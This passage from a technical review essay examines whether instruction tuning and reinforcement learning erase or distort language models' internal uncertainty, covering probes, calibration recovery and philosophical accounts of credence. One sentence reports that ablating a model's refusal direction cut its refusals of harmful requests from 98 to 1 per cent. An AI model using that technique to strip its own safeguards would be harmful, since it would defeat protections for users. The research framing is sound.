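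A large loss of information at this step would be surprising. Llama 3.1 8B uses a linear map to compute about 128,000 logits from a normalised state of 4,096 numbers, and with a map of that shape, one can generally recover the state from the logits. For the last layer, it makes more sense to test whether an easily read quantity, such as the probability of the chosen token, still tracks correctness.

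A probe is also a classifier that the researcher adds, so its success does not show whether any later layer of the model uses the same information.

### Truth directions survive instruction tuning

Du and colleagues compared how base and fine-tuned models separate true statements from false ones. They used simple sentences, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. The truth direction is the difference between the two averages:

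$$t^{l} = \operatorname{mean}\bigl(h^{l} \mid \text{true}\bigr) - \operatorname{mean}\bigl(h^{l} \mid \text{false}\bigr)$$

They computed the direction at one layer per family, layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 in Mistral 7B. The directions from the base and fine-tuned models had high cosine similarity. They then built a probe from each direction using five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives each probe's accuracy on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

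| Test statements | Direction from the Instruct model (%) | Direction from the base model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's direction did better in three of the six tests and trailed by at most 2.3 points in the others. In Mistral, the largest difference was 4.7 points, in favour of the base direction.

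The direction also affects the output. Du and colleagues added it to the hidden states in layers 8 to 12 to push the model's verdict from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or back. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's direction produced 66 to 90 per cent of the largest possible shift, depending on the statements. This was always within 4 percentage points of the result from the Instruct model's own direction.

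Not every direction taken from a base model transfers this well. The same researchers found that removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95 per cent. The method can therefore detect a direction that fine-tuning has changed.

Patching gave a less symmetrical result. Du and colleagues replaced the hidden states for a false statement with those for a true one that differed only in its subject. A state carried the relevant knowledge if patching it in changed the model's verdict. The positions of these states were almost the same in the base and fine-tuned models, with correlations above 0.96 in every case but one, where the fine-tuned model did the task too badly for the test to mean much. Base states nearly always worked in the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuned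 states often failed in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning kept the old representations usable and added new ones. Laubrock, however, did transfer most of an SFT model's improvement on negated statements back to its OLMo 2 base.

All of this concerns whether a sentence is true, which is not quite the same as how sure the model should be of its own answer. A model could separate true from false city names perfectly at layer 12 and still give a wrong answer about an obscure musician a probability of 0.95. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) studies confidence more directly, by extracting directions related to it from base models and adding them to their instruction-tuned versions. In all three families tested, this steering changed the tuned models' stated confidence, so the later layers of a tuned model still respond to the base model's confidence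 direction. But steering can't show whether the tuned model's own position along that direction tracks correctness.

### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Overconfidence may come from a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward block, known as entropy neurons. They have large output weights but write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so they barely favour one token over another. They act through the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length. If they add a large component in these directions, the rest of the state shrinks and the logits move closer together.

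Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3 and the entropy neurons add a component of length 4 at right angles to it, so the total length is 5. If the neurons stop activating, the length drops to 3, and the normalisation makes every logit 5/3 times as large. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 3.33, 1.67 and 0, which raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.82 without changing the ranking.

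Du and colleagues matched entropy neurons in the last layer between base and fine-tuned models. To find these neurons, they kept the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, then chose the ten whose direct effects on the logits varied least between tokens. The neurons shared by both models also had similar weights, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence.

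That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. The test compares the neurons' weights, but in the example, confidence rose because the neurons' activity changed while every weight in the last block stayed fixed. Earlier layers could cause such a change by sending the neurons different inputs. The result still makes it unlikely that fine-tuning recruits a new set of entropy neurons. Measuring how strongly the same neurons respond to the same questions in both models would test whether fine-tuning changes their activity.

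### Recovering the base model's confidence

Tan and colleagues tried to undo the overconfidence, first by taking confidence scores from the base model. They had the fine-tuned model answer a question, ran the question and answer through the base model, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.1725 to 0.0309.

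Running a second model is expensive, so they also trained a linear map from the fine-tuned model's last hidden state $h_F$ to the base model's last hidden state $h_B$ on the same text. Training needs no labels for right and wrong answers:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \operatorname{mean}\,\bigl\|W h_F + b - h_B\bigr\|^2$$

Tan and colleagues then applied the base model's output layer to the mapped state and averaged the token probabilities as before. This gave an ECE of 0.0387 and recovered about 94 per cent of the improvement from running the base model. They infer that post-training does not entirely remove the calibration information and that a simple transformation can recover it.

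A comparison in their results helps to test this. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which the researchers fitted to labelled answers. It uses only the fine-tuned model's output. The Brier score in the next table is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike ECE, it also improves when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better on both measures.

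| Source of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | MMLU ECE | MMLU Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| Its own probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Linear map to the base model's state | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.150 |
| Base model run on the answer | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

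On TriviaQA, rescaling the fine-tuned model's outputs with a single temperature corrects its confidence at least as well as using the base model's probabilities. The fine-tuned model's output probabilities evidently still track correctness, and fine-tuning mostly stretched their scale, so the uncertainty can be recovered without looking inside the network. On MMLU, temperature scaling corrects the average confidence, but the rescaled probabilities separate right from wrong answers much less well than the base model's do. The linear map closes most of that gap, so the fine-tuned model's last hidden state carries information about correctness that its rescaled answer probabilities express poorly. The counterexample suggests that a richer decoder of the full logits might do as well. Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 show the same contrast between the two datasets.

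There are several reasons not to read this as proof that the fine-tuned model retains an accurate sense of its own uncertainty and merely misreports it:

- The map has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers, and its training target is the base model's state. The procedure shows that an outsider with access to the base model can reconstruct the base model's confidence. Nothing in the fine-tuned model performs that reconstruction, and Tan and colleagues leave its answers unchanged.
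- A map fitted by squared error tends to pull uncertain predictions towards the average. That could flatten the token probabilities and so lower the ECE of an overconfident model, even with little information about which answers are wrong.
- The base model is a poor reference on other questions. When it scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers, its ECE was 0.187 on WebQuestions, 0.246 on Natural Questions and 0.296 on SQuAD. The map inherits these errors.
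- The success of a linear map varies. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA it gave an ECE of 0.139, and a small nonlinear network gave 0.050. For Llama the order was reversed, with 0.153 for the nonlinear network.

The map has the clear advantage of transferring better to new datasets than temperature scaling does. A temperature that suits easy questions leaves a model overconfident on hard ones. When Tan and colleagues fitted each method on one dataset and applied it to another, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average, while the map's stayed about the same.

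### Training a model to state its confidence

If useful uncertainty survives in the hidden states, a little training might be enough to get it into the model's answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested this with reinforcement learning. Their model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $p$. The reward was $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

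$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is largest when $p = q$. The model therefore earns most by stating its real chance of success.

The model that Guo and colleagues call the base model was already a chat model. One table labels it "Llama-3-8B (base)", but the description of the main experiments names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Comparing it with its further-trained version therefore can't show what the original post-training did.

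Within those limits, calibration improved greatly, with ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, while average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40. The model's confidence on each question also became a better guide to how often it answered that question correctly. The correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.52, which a uniform cut in confidence could not have caused.

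On TriviaQA, ECE only fell from 0.242 to 0.211. The trained model was right 68 per cent of the time, but its average confidence works out at about 48 per cent. Training had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence, and ECE penalizes both equally.

Guo and colleagues compared the models' hidden states at the token where the confidence appears. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer, and the output distributions differed mainly at the confidence digit. The logit lens showed that the starting model's late layers gave high confidence scores to right and wrong answers alike, while the trained model's late layers gave many wrong answers lower scores. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that the pretrained model already had. The high CKA is compatible with that, but also with a small new feature, which CKA would barely detect. And because the starting point was a chat model,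 the signal could have come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

They also trained a second version to write the marker "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. Training penalized a wrong answer less if the marker had appeared. This time CKA fell steadily through the late layers, although the weight changes were similar in size and location. The researchers attribute the difference to the task, which required the model to build a new state to produce the marker. The marker version also began with a supervised warm-up, and supervised fine-tuning generally changes activations more than reinforcement learning does. If the confidence version had no warm-up, this may also have contributed to the difference.

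Patching suggested that the confidence digit depends on text that comes much earlier. Replacing the hidden state at the digit's position hardly affected the output, while replacing the state at a random position in the reasoning affected it more. As with Laubrock's negated statements, the model may compute a difference somewhere other than where it becomes visible. Guo and colleagues treat the patching result as suggestive, because each patch changed only one state.

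Stated confidence can also track a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trained probes on the hidden state after a model had answered, some to predict whether the answer was right and others to predict whether the model would commit to it or abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision to commit explained 58 per cent of the variance in the commitment probe's scores at the best layer, while correctness explained 3 per cent of the variance in the correctness probe's scores. Much of the commitment signal arose only after the model had answered. A direction that looks like confidence after an answer may therefore reflect that the model has settled on one. That would also fit the higher confidence models give to answers that appear in their own turn.

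### The missing baseline in the reasoning-model probes

The main evidence that fine-tuning removes information about uncertainty comes from Yao and colleagues. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of a TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and held out 20 per cent of the questions for testing. Probe accuracy was 16 to 38 points lower in models trained by SFT alone or by reinforcement learning alone than in the models they came from. It was higher, not lower, in two models that had gone through both stages. They concluded that the models trained by only one method had partly lost the uncertainty information in their hidden states.

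| Fine-tuned model | Reported probe accuracy (%) | Model's own accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 34.4 | 34.4 | 65.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 15.5 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

For all five fine-tuned models and four of the five starting models, the reported probe accuracy is identical to the model's score on the questions themselves. A probe that always predicted "correct" would score close to the model's own accuracy, but on a random fifth of the questions the two figures would usually differ by several tenths of a point. It seems more likely that the table contains the wrong numbers.

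The probe figures can't support the paper's conclusion. The paper gives no chance level, and for three of the models, always predicting that the model's answer was wrong would be more accurate than the reported probe. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that rule would be right 84.5 per cent of the time, against 15.5 per cent for the probe. The apparent fall in probe accuracy is just the fall in the models' accuracy on trivia. The separate finding that some of these models' sampled answers were worse calibrated does not depend on the probes.

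AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on how often the model is right. It is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used it on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that forecasts events. Probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, predicted whether its forecast would turn out right with an AUROC of about 0.76. This model's hidden states therefore contain substantial information about whether its forecasts will be right, but without a base model for comparison, we cannot tell whether training increased or reduced that information.

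The forecasting study also found that the probes' calibration depended on their design. Two types of probe separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated. A well-calibrated probe is therefore weak evidence that the model itself contains a well-calibrated probability, because the calibration may come from training the probe.

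### Frozen and refitted probes

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tests more cleanly whether training removes information, though the information it tests is not uncertainty. Each prompt lists pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one name. A probe has to read the right task from the model's hidden state. The study followed a version of Olmo 3 7B that was trained with reinforcement learning on code directly from the base model.

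Over 2,400 training steps, the model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe on the hidden states showed no trend. Taken alone, this would suggest that the model kept the information but used it less well. The researchers warn that failing to detect a trend is not evidence that nothing changed.

A second set of measurements supports the warning. It compares a frozen probe, trained once on the base model, with a probe refitted at every checkpoint.

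| Probe | Accuracy at the base model | Accuracy at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted | 0.864 | 0.792 |

Refitting recovers just over half of what the frozen probe lost. That part of the loss occurred because the probe no longer fit the hidden states, and it would also affect a monitor built on a base model. The refitted probe still lost 7 points, a statistically significant decline. Fine-tuning may have removed some information or changed it into a form that is harder to decode with a linear probe.

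These results conflict with those of Du and colleagues, whose truth probes transferred from the base model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a loss of at most 2.3 points. The two studies differ in the model, the training and the property that the probe reads, all of which could matter. A model has learned common facts from many texts, and true and false statements may differ along a strong, stable direction. To track pairings that exist only in the current prompt, the model has to keep ten arbitrary links apart. Uncertainty about an answer could resemble either case. Until someone has compared frozen and refitted confidence probes on the same pair of models, it would be unwise to assume that they transfer as well as truth probes.

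On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary instruction tuning distorts the model's uncertainty information rather than erasing it. The truth and confidence directions still work, and a one-number correction restores calibration on TriviaQA. The effect of long reinforcement learning is less certain, because the best-known evidence of loss has no usable baseline and the decline seen with the refitted probe concerns a different kind of information.

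### The depth at which confidence forms

Most of these probes are most accurate well before the output. The forecasting model's correctness probes peaked at layers 19 to 24 of 36. Guo and colleagues predicted which answers were wrong from the states around the "uncertain" marker, with an AUROC of 0.74 at both layer 16 and the last of Llama's 32 layers. The output probabilities take their final form at the end of the network, so that is a natural place to look for the cause of overconfidence.

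Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked calibration through the depth of several open models and concluded that the whole forward pass shapes it, not just the final projection. Earlier work had tied calibration to parts of the last layer, such as entropy neurons and the directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. The new conclusion fits the failure of entropy neurons to explain the change in confidence. It also fits the effect of whose turn an answer appears in, which must come through the hidden states. But it does not imply that fine-tuning altered every layer involved, since fine-tuning could change only one stage of the process.

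Predictions decoded from each layer may not reveal where fine-tuning changes a model's uncertainty. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens and found that the probability of the eventual answer followed largely similar paths through the layers whether the model was certain or uncertain. A layer-by-layer curve for the chosen token could therefore look normal even in a model whose confidence no longer follows its accuracy.

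The linear map from the fine-tuned model's last state also does not show which layer introduced the distortion. It corrects the state after all the layers have run, so it could work equally well whether the distortion entered at layer 10 or layer 32.

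## What late or distributed divergence would imply about credence

Much of the base model's information about uncertainty seems to survive ordinary instruction tuning. It is tempting to conclude that the fine-tuned model still has the base model's degrees of belief and merely overstates them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A base model's probabilities express how uncertain it is about an answer.
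2. The hidden states that carry this uncertainty survive fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning changes only how the last layers express it.
4. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps the base model's credence, and its output misreports that credence.

Suppose the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.96. If the argument works, the fine-tuned model's credence is still 0.75. Late divergence is evidence mainly for premise 3. It doesn't bear on premise 1, which would be just as doubtful even if the two models were identical until the last layer.

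### Premise 1: whether token probabilities concern the world

A credence attaches to a proposition, while an output probability attaches to a token. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, look for a rule that would convert one into the other. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "sure" and other affirmative words, 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to unrelated tokens. Three possible rules give three different credences:

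| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| The probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| The total for all affirmative tokens | 0.60 |
| The affirmative total divided by the affirmative and negative totals combined | 0.75 |

Keeling and Street reject all three. The first leaves out synonyms. Under the second, the credences for and against the proposition don't add up to 1. The third leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities without changing the proposition. These problems affect comparisons between models, because fine-tuning changes wording. If it taught this model to write "Yes" wherever it used to write "sure", measured confidence would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 under the first rule and stay the same under the other two.

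A further objection is that a base model predicts text, so its probabilities may describe what people write. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viewers who say whether a Van Gogh painting makes them feel content or sad. A prediction of 50 per cent for each is equally accurate whether half the viewers are sure they feel content and half are sure they feel sad, or every viewer is torn. A model trained with a log score on one observed choice at a time learns only the overall frequencies. Next-token training also uses a log score, so a base model's 0.75 for Canberra could mean that three quarters of writers get the capital right.

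Calibration gives some reason to doubt the simplest version of this objection. If three quarters of writers answered each question in a set correctly, a model that copied their frequencies would give each top answer a probability of 0.75 and be right every time. It would be badly underconfident, but base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also reply to the general claim that a text predictor cannot have beliefs. They argue that this claim confuses the goal of training with the means of meeting it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so is useful. A network might likewise predict text better by representing the facts the text describes. This reply allows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but it does not show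 that any particular output probability is a credence.

### Premise 2: whether the model uses what survives

Tan and colleagues recovered the base model's confidence with a linear map, and Du and colleagues transferred truth directions between models. Both results suggest that the base model's credence survives fine-tuning. As evidence against this, probes refitted during reinforcement learning lost some accuracy, although they measured a different kind of information.

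Truth directions are also weaker evidence for credence than for belief in general. Keeling and Street note that a state could separate true from false statements without coming in degrees. It might not even be belief-like, since a probe could succeed by detecting a desire that happened to correlate with truth.

The larger objection is that a probe can decode information the model never uses. Researchers usually respond by steering the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows why this only partly answers the objection. On questions that Pythia 1.4B got wrong, the researchers used directions built from a probe's weights to push the model's hidden state towards either the correct answer or the answer the probe had decoded.

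| Pretraining step | Wrong answers | Repaired by steering to the correct answer | Repaired by steering to the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 |

The two interventions are identical whenever the probe decodes the correct answer. At step 8,000, the probe must therefore have been wrong in at least 183 of the 298 cases (239 minus 56). Steering along its directions still repaired most of the errors. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model may not have stored the right value along it.

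A stronger test would use differences that arise naturally. It would take two questions on which the model's internal confidence differs, swap the relevant states between them, and check whether the model's answer, hedging and stated confidence all change accordingly.

### Premise 3: whether late layers only report

A late rise in divergence does not show that fine-tuning changed only the late layers, since Zhou found that the late layers' effect often depends on fine-tuned early layers. Even if the change is confined to the late layers, it could still alter the credence itself, because late layers also compute.

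Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that probes for truth work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. A model may need to assess "A" and "B" before it can assess "A and B". Suppose it has credences of 0.8 and 0.7 in two independent statements, and layer 28 multiplies them to get 0.56 for the conjunction. If fine-tuning changes layer 28 so that it takes the lower of the two numbers, the result becomes 0.7. Fine-tuning has then changed the model's credence in the conjunction and made it less coherent, rather than hidden the old credence, since no earlier layer contains the 0.56.

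One could narrow premise 3 to the readout, which treats every hidden state the same way. A change there looks much more like a change of expression. But saying that the readout changed is a much stronger claim than saying that the models diverge late, and a readout change cannot explain why models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn of a conversation.

### From a surviving state to a misreported credence

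Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the surviving state still works as a credence in the fine-tuned model. Similarity between the models can't establish this. If someone copies a table of weather frequencies from one computer to another, the tables match, but neither computer has a belief about rain.

If a probe can still recover a probability of 0.75 from the fine-tuned model, but the model answers, hedges and accepts bets as expected at 0.96, then the 0.75 does not guide its behaviour and is better described as a remnant of the base model. If the model instead states 96 per cent but turns down bets that would be worth taking at 0.96 and not at 0.75, it could reasonably be described as misreporting. The two cases could have the same layer-by-layer curve, so only the model's behaviour across several tasks can distinguish them.

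The word "misreporting" also assumes that the output probability is a report of the model's internal estimate. After reinforcement learning, it may be closer to how often the model chooses an answer. If "yes" is right 60 per cent of the time and the model earns 1 point for each right answer, always answering "yes" earns 0.60 points on average. Answering "yes" only 60 per cent of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, even if the model's internal estimate stays at 0.6. That gap isn't misreporting, just as a person who is 60 per cent sure doesn't misreport their confidence by always picking the likelier answer.

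### Three changes to an output probability

The way fine-tuning changed the base model's probability determines how much of it an observer can recover from the output. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", it is easiest to work with odds, $p/(1-p)$.

| Change | Base probability of "yes" | Fine-tuned probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Triple every logit | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| Triple every logit | 0.60 | 0.771 |
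| Add 2 to the "yes" logit | 0.75 | 0.957 |
| Add 2 to the "yes" logit | 0.25 | 0.711 |
| Add 1.10 on this prompt | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Add 3.30 on this prompt | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Tripling the logits cubes the odds, so a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3) becomes 0.964 (odds of 27). Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by a temperature of 3 reverses the change exactly. Keeling and Street worry that users can distort a model's apparent credence by choosing a temperature, and suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, may be the least arbitrary. That suggestion doesn't settle how to compare models, because fine-tuning can produce the same distortion by changing the weights. In this example, the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 3 matches its base at a temperature of 1.

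Adding 2 to the "yes" logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^2$, or about 7.39. This can reverse an answer, for example by raising the probability of "yes" from 0.25 to 0.711. Changing the temperature can't undo the reversal, because dividing the logits by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. An observer who knows the offset can undo it by subtracting 2 from the "yes" logit.

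The observer may be able to find the offset from the output. Suppose the base model's probability of "yes" was 0.75 for a statement and 0.25 for its negation. The fine-tuned values, 0.957 and 0.711, add up to 1.67 rather than 1, which shows that something is wrong. Their log-odds are 3.10 and 0.90, which average to the offset, 2. This works only if the base model's two probabilities added up to 1 and the offset is the same for both questions.

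An offset that varies by prompt is much harder to reverse. It might be large when the user has said the answer is yes, and small otherwise. An output of 0.90 could then come from a base probability of 0.75 or 0.25, and an observer couldn't tell which from the output alone. The observer would need more information, such as the base model's answer, the answer to the same question without the user's opinion, or a hidden state from before the offset enters. The base probability may still be present inside the network even though it can't be recovered from the output.

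We can't tell from the form of the change how deep in the model it occurred. The logits could triple because fine-tuning increased the scale of the final normalisation, or because it made an early layer strengthen the feature from which later layers compute them.

### What KL-penalised reinforcement learning leaves open

RLHF commonly rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model's distribution over answers, $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

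$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the distribution that does this best:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives the proof, which rewrites the objective as $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

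Suppose the starting model is the base model, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.75. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight of "yes" is then $0.75 \times e^2 \approx 5.54$ and the weight of "no" is 0.25, so "yes" ends up with a probability of 0.957. This is equivalent to adding 2 to the "yes" logit. In general, the offset is the difference between the two rewards divided by $\beta$, so it is constant only if that difference is the same for every prompt. Tripling the logits would require a reward that rises with the base model's log-probability.

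The formula has terms for whole answers, their probabilities and their rewards, but none for layers. A network could reach the same distribution by adding the reward term to its final logits or by changing its early layers. One could even reach it without changing any weights, by drawing answers from the base model and keeping each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The accepted answers would then be distributed as $\pi^*$, although the hidden states would be identical to the base model's at every depth. Korbak and colleagues describe such methods, which work on top of the original model, as another way to approximate the same target. Since all these routes lead to the same optimum, the optimum is no evidence for either late or distributed divergence.

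Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The evidence is that an answer scores well, so this interpretation does not imply that the fine-tuned model has updated a credence about the world. A high score is evidence about what is true when the reward measures correctness, and about what people like to read when it measures approval.

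Actual training may also end far from the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Without a penalty, the model does best by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Base probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60 would then both become 1, and no correction to the output could recover the original values.

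### Three readings of distributed divergence

If the two models differ through much of their depth, the fine-tuned model may just encode the same information differently. One should check this, for example by refitting a probe, before concluding that fine-tuning destroyed the base model's credence. If the difference is more than a change of encoding, it has three competing interpretations.

Fine-tuning may have revised the credence. A revision can be an improvement, because the base model's uncertainty is not the correct amount just because it came first. Take 100 fixed answers, of which 60 are right, and three models that assign confidence to them:

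| Model | Confidence | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 for all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuned A | 0.90 for 60 answers, 0.15 for 40 | 54 of 60, 6 of 40 | 0.105 |
| Fine-tuned B | 0.90 for 60 answers, 0.15 for 40 | 36 of 60, 24 of 40 | 0.375 |

Model A is now more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Its expected calibration error is zero, the same as the base model's, so that measure would not detect the improvement. Model B's confidence has moved exactly as far from the base model's, but its new values are unrelated to which answers are right. Model B fits the second reading, in which fine-tuning damaged the credence. The size of the divergence is the same for both models, so the test has to include whether the answers are true.

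On the third reading, the model has a state that no longer plays the role of credence. A state that once reflected how likely an answer was to be right might now reflect whether the model has committed to it. A state that has lost this role might still predict correctness very well, yet have no effect on whether the model hedges, checks its work or accepts a bet, whereas a damaged credence would still guide those choices, though badly.

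It is also unclear whether a base model and its fine-tuned version should count as one believer who has changed its mind. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay consistent while training changes its weights. If they are right, a large difference between the two models is not evidence that either lacks beliefs.

### How accounts of belief treat depth

Functionalists identify a belief by its causes and effects. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that this does not settle whether an artificial system has beliefs until one specifies which causes and effects matter. A language model may not qualify if they are taken from the detailed workings of human psychology, because its internal construction is so different. It would qualify more easily if they were taken from everyday generalisations about belief and action.

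For a functionalist, a layer's depth matters only because it limits what a state there can do. The state after the last layer goes only to the readout, so it can affect later text only through the emitted token. A state in the middle of the network can influence many later computations, including those at later tokens. Credences are supposed to guide a wide range of behaviour, so the middle is a more plausible place for them. This gives some support to the argument from late divergence, because a change confined to the very end of the network would leave any such widely used state intact.

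Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's behaviour well enough, so layer depth doesn't directly matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this criterion into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tried to predict some of the answers from a single number $z$, inferred from the other answers and interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

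For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ranked 80 to 95 per cent of answer pairs and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

For a yes-or-no question $j$, Smolin and Wilder's formula is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = a_j + b_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

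where $\mathrm{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds. Tripling the logits corresponds to $b_j = 3$, and adding 2 to the "yes" logit corresponds to $a_j = 2$. Either change could therefore leave $z$ at 0.75 and alter only how the belief leads to an answer.

If an offset varies from case to case but shifts all 16 answers about a given case together, the method yields a new $z$, and an interpretationist would say that the belief has changed. If it shifts each answer differently, no single number predicts the answers well, and there is less reason to attribute a belief to the model. The method also ties the scale of $z$ to the probabilities the model states. A model that consistently stated and acted on 0.96 would therefore count as having a credence of about 0.96, even if a probe could still recover 0.75.

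Representationalists look for a state inside the model that stands for how likely a statement is to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein take this approach for practical reasons, while accepting that many accounts of belief do not require such a state. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly right where one would expect the model to know the answer.
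- Coherence: they respect logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change them.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in producing its output.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why high accuracy is not enough to establish that a probe detects truth. They tested probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which suggests that the probes had picked up something other than truth.

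Under these standards, beliefs about simple and complex sentences could be at different layers, as long as one method could find them across subjects. For the argument from late divergence to work, the recovered 0.75 would have to meet the standards in the fine-tuned model. Tan and colleagues showed that recovered confidence can be well calibrated, which bears on accuracy, but they did not show that the fine-tuned model uses it. A representationalist would also want the recovered probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

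Other philosophers treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, arguing that attempts to define it through bets or preferences have failed. On this view, neither behaviour nor internal structure defines a credence, though both could be evidence of one.

Keeling and Street understand credences as psychologically real states that help cause behaviour. In 2024 they judged the evidence for such states in language models inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the interpretationist case considerably, but they do not identify a state of this kind. A representationalist and an interpretationist could therefore agree on every measurement of a fine-tuned model and still disagree about whether its credence is 0.75 or 0.96.

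### Patterns, interpretations and further tests

| Pattern of divergence | What it would support | Further test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states match at every layer, and only the readout differs | A change in expression | Fit one scale and one offset, then check them on new kinds of prompt |
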